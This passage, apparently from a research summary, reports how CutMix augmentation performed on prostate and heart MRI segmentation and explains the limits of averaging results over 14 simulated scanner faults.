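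For the prostate, CutMix scored more than 5 points below the best published model trained on the new dataset itself, which reached 82.6%. For the heart, it scored about the same as the corresponding model, at 88.2%. Vaish and colleagues attribute the prostate gap to how much the organ varies between patients, for instance with age, and doubt that augmentation can remove it without prior knowledge of those differences. Experienced MRI technicians helped set the strengths of the 14 simulated faults because there was little data on how severe such faults are in practice, so the average over all 14 does not predict the error rate at any particular hospital.
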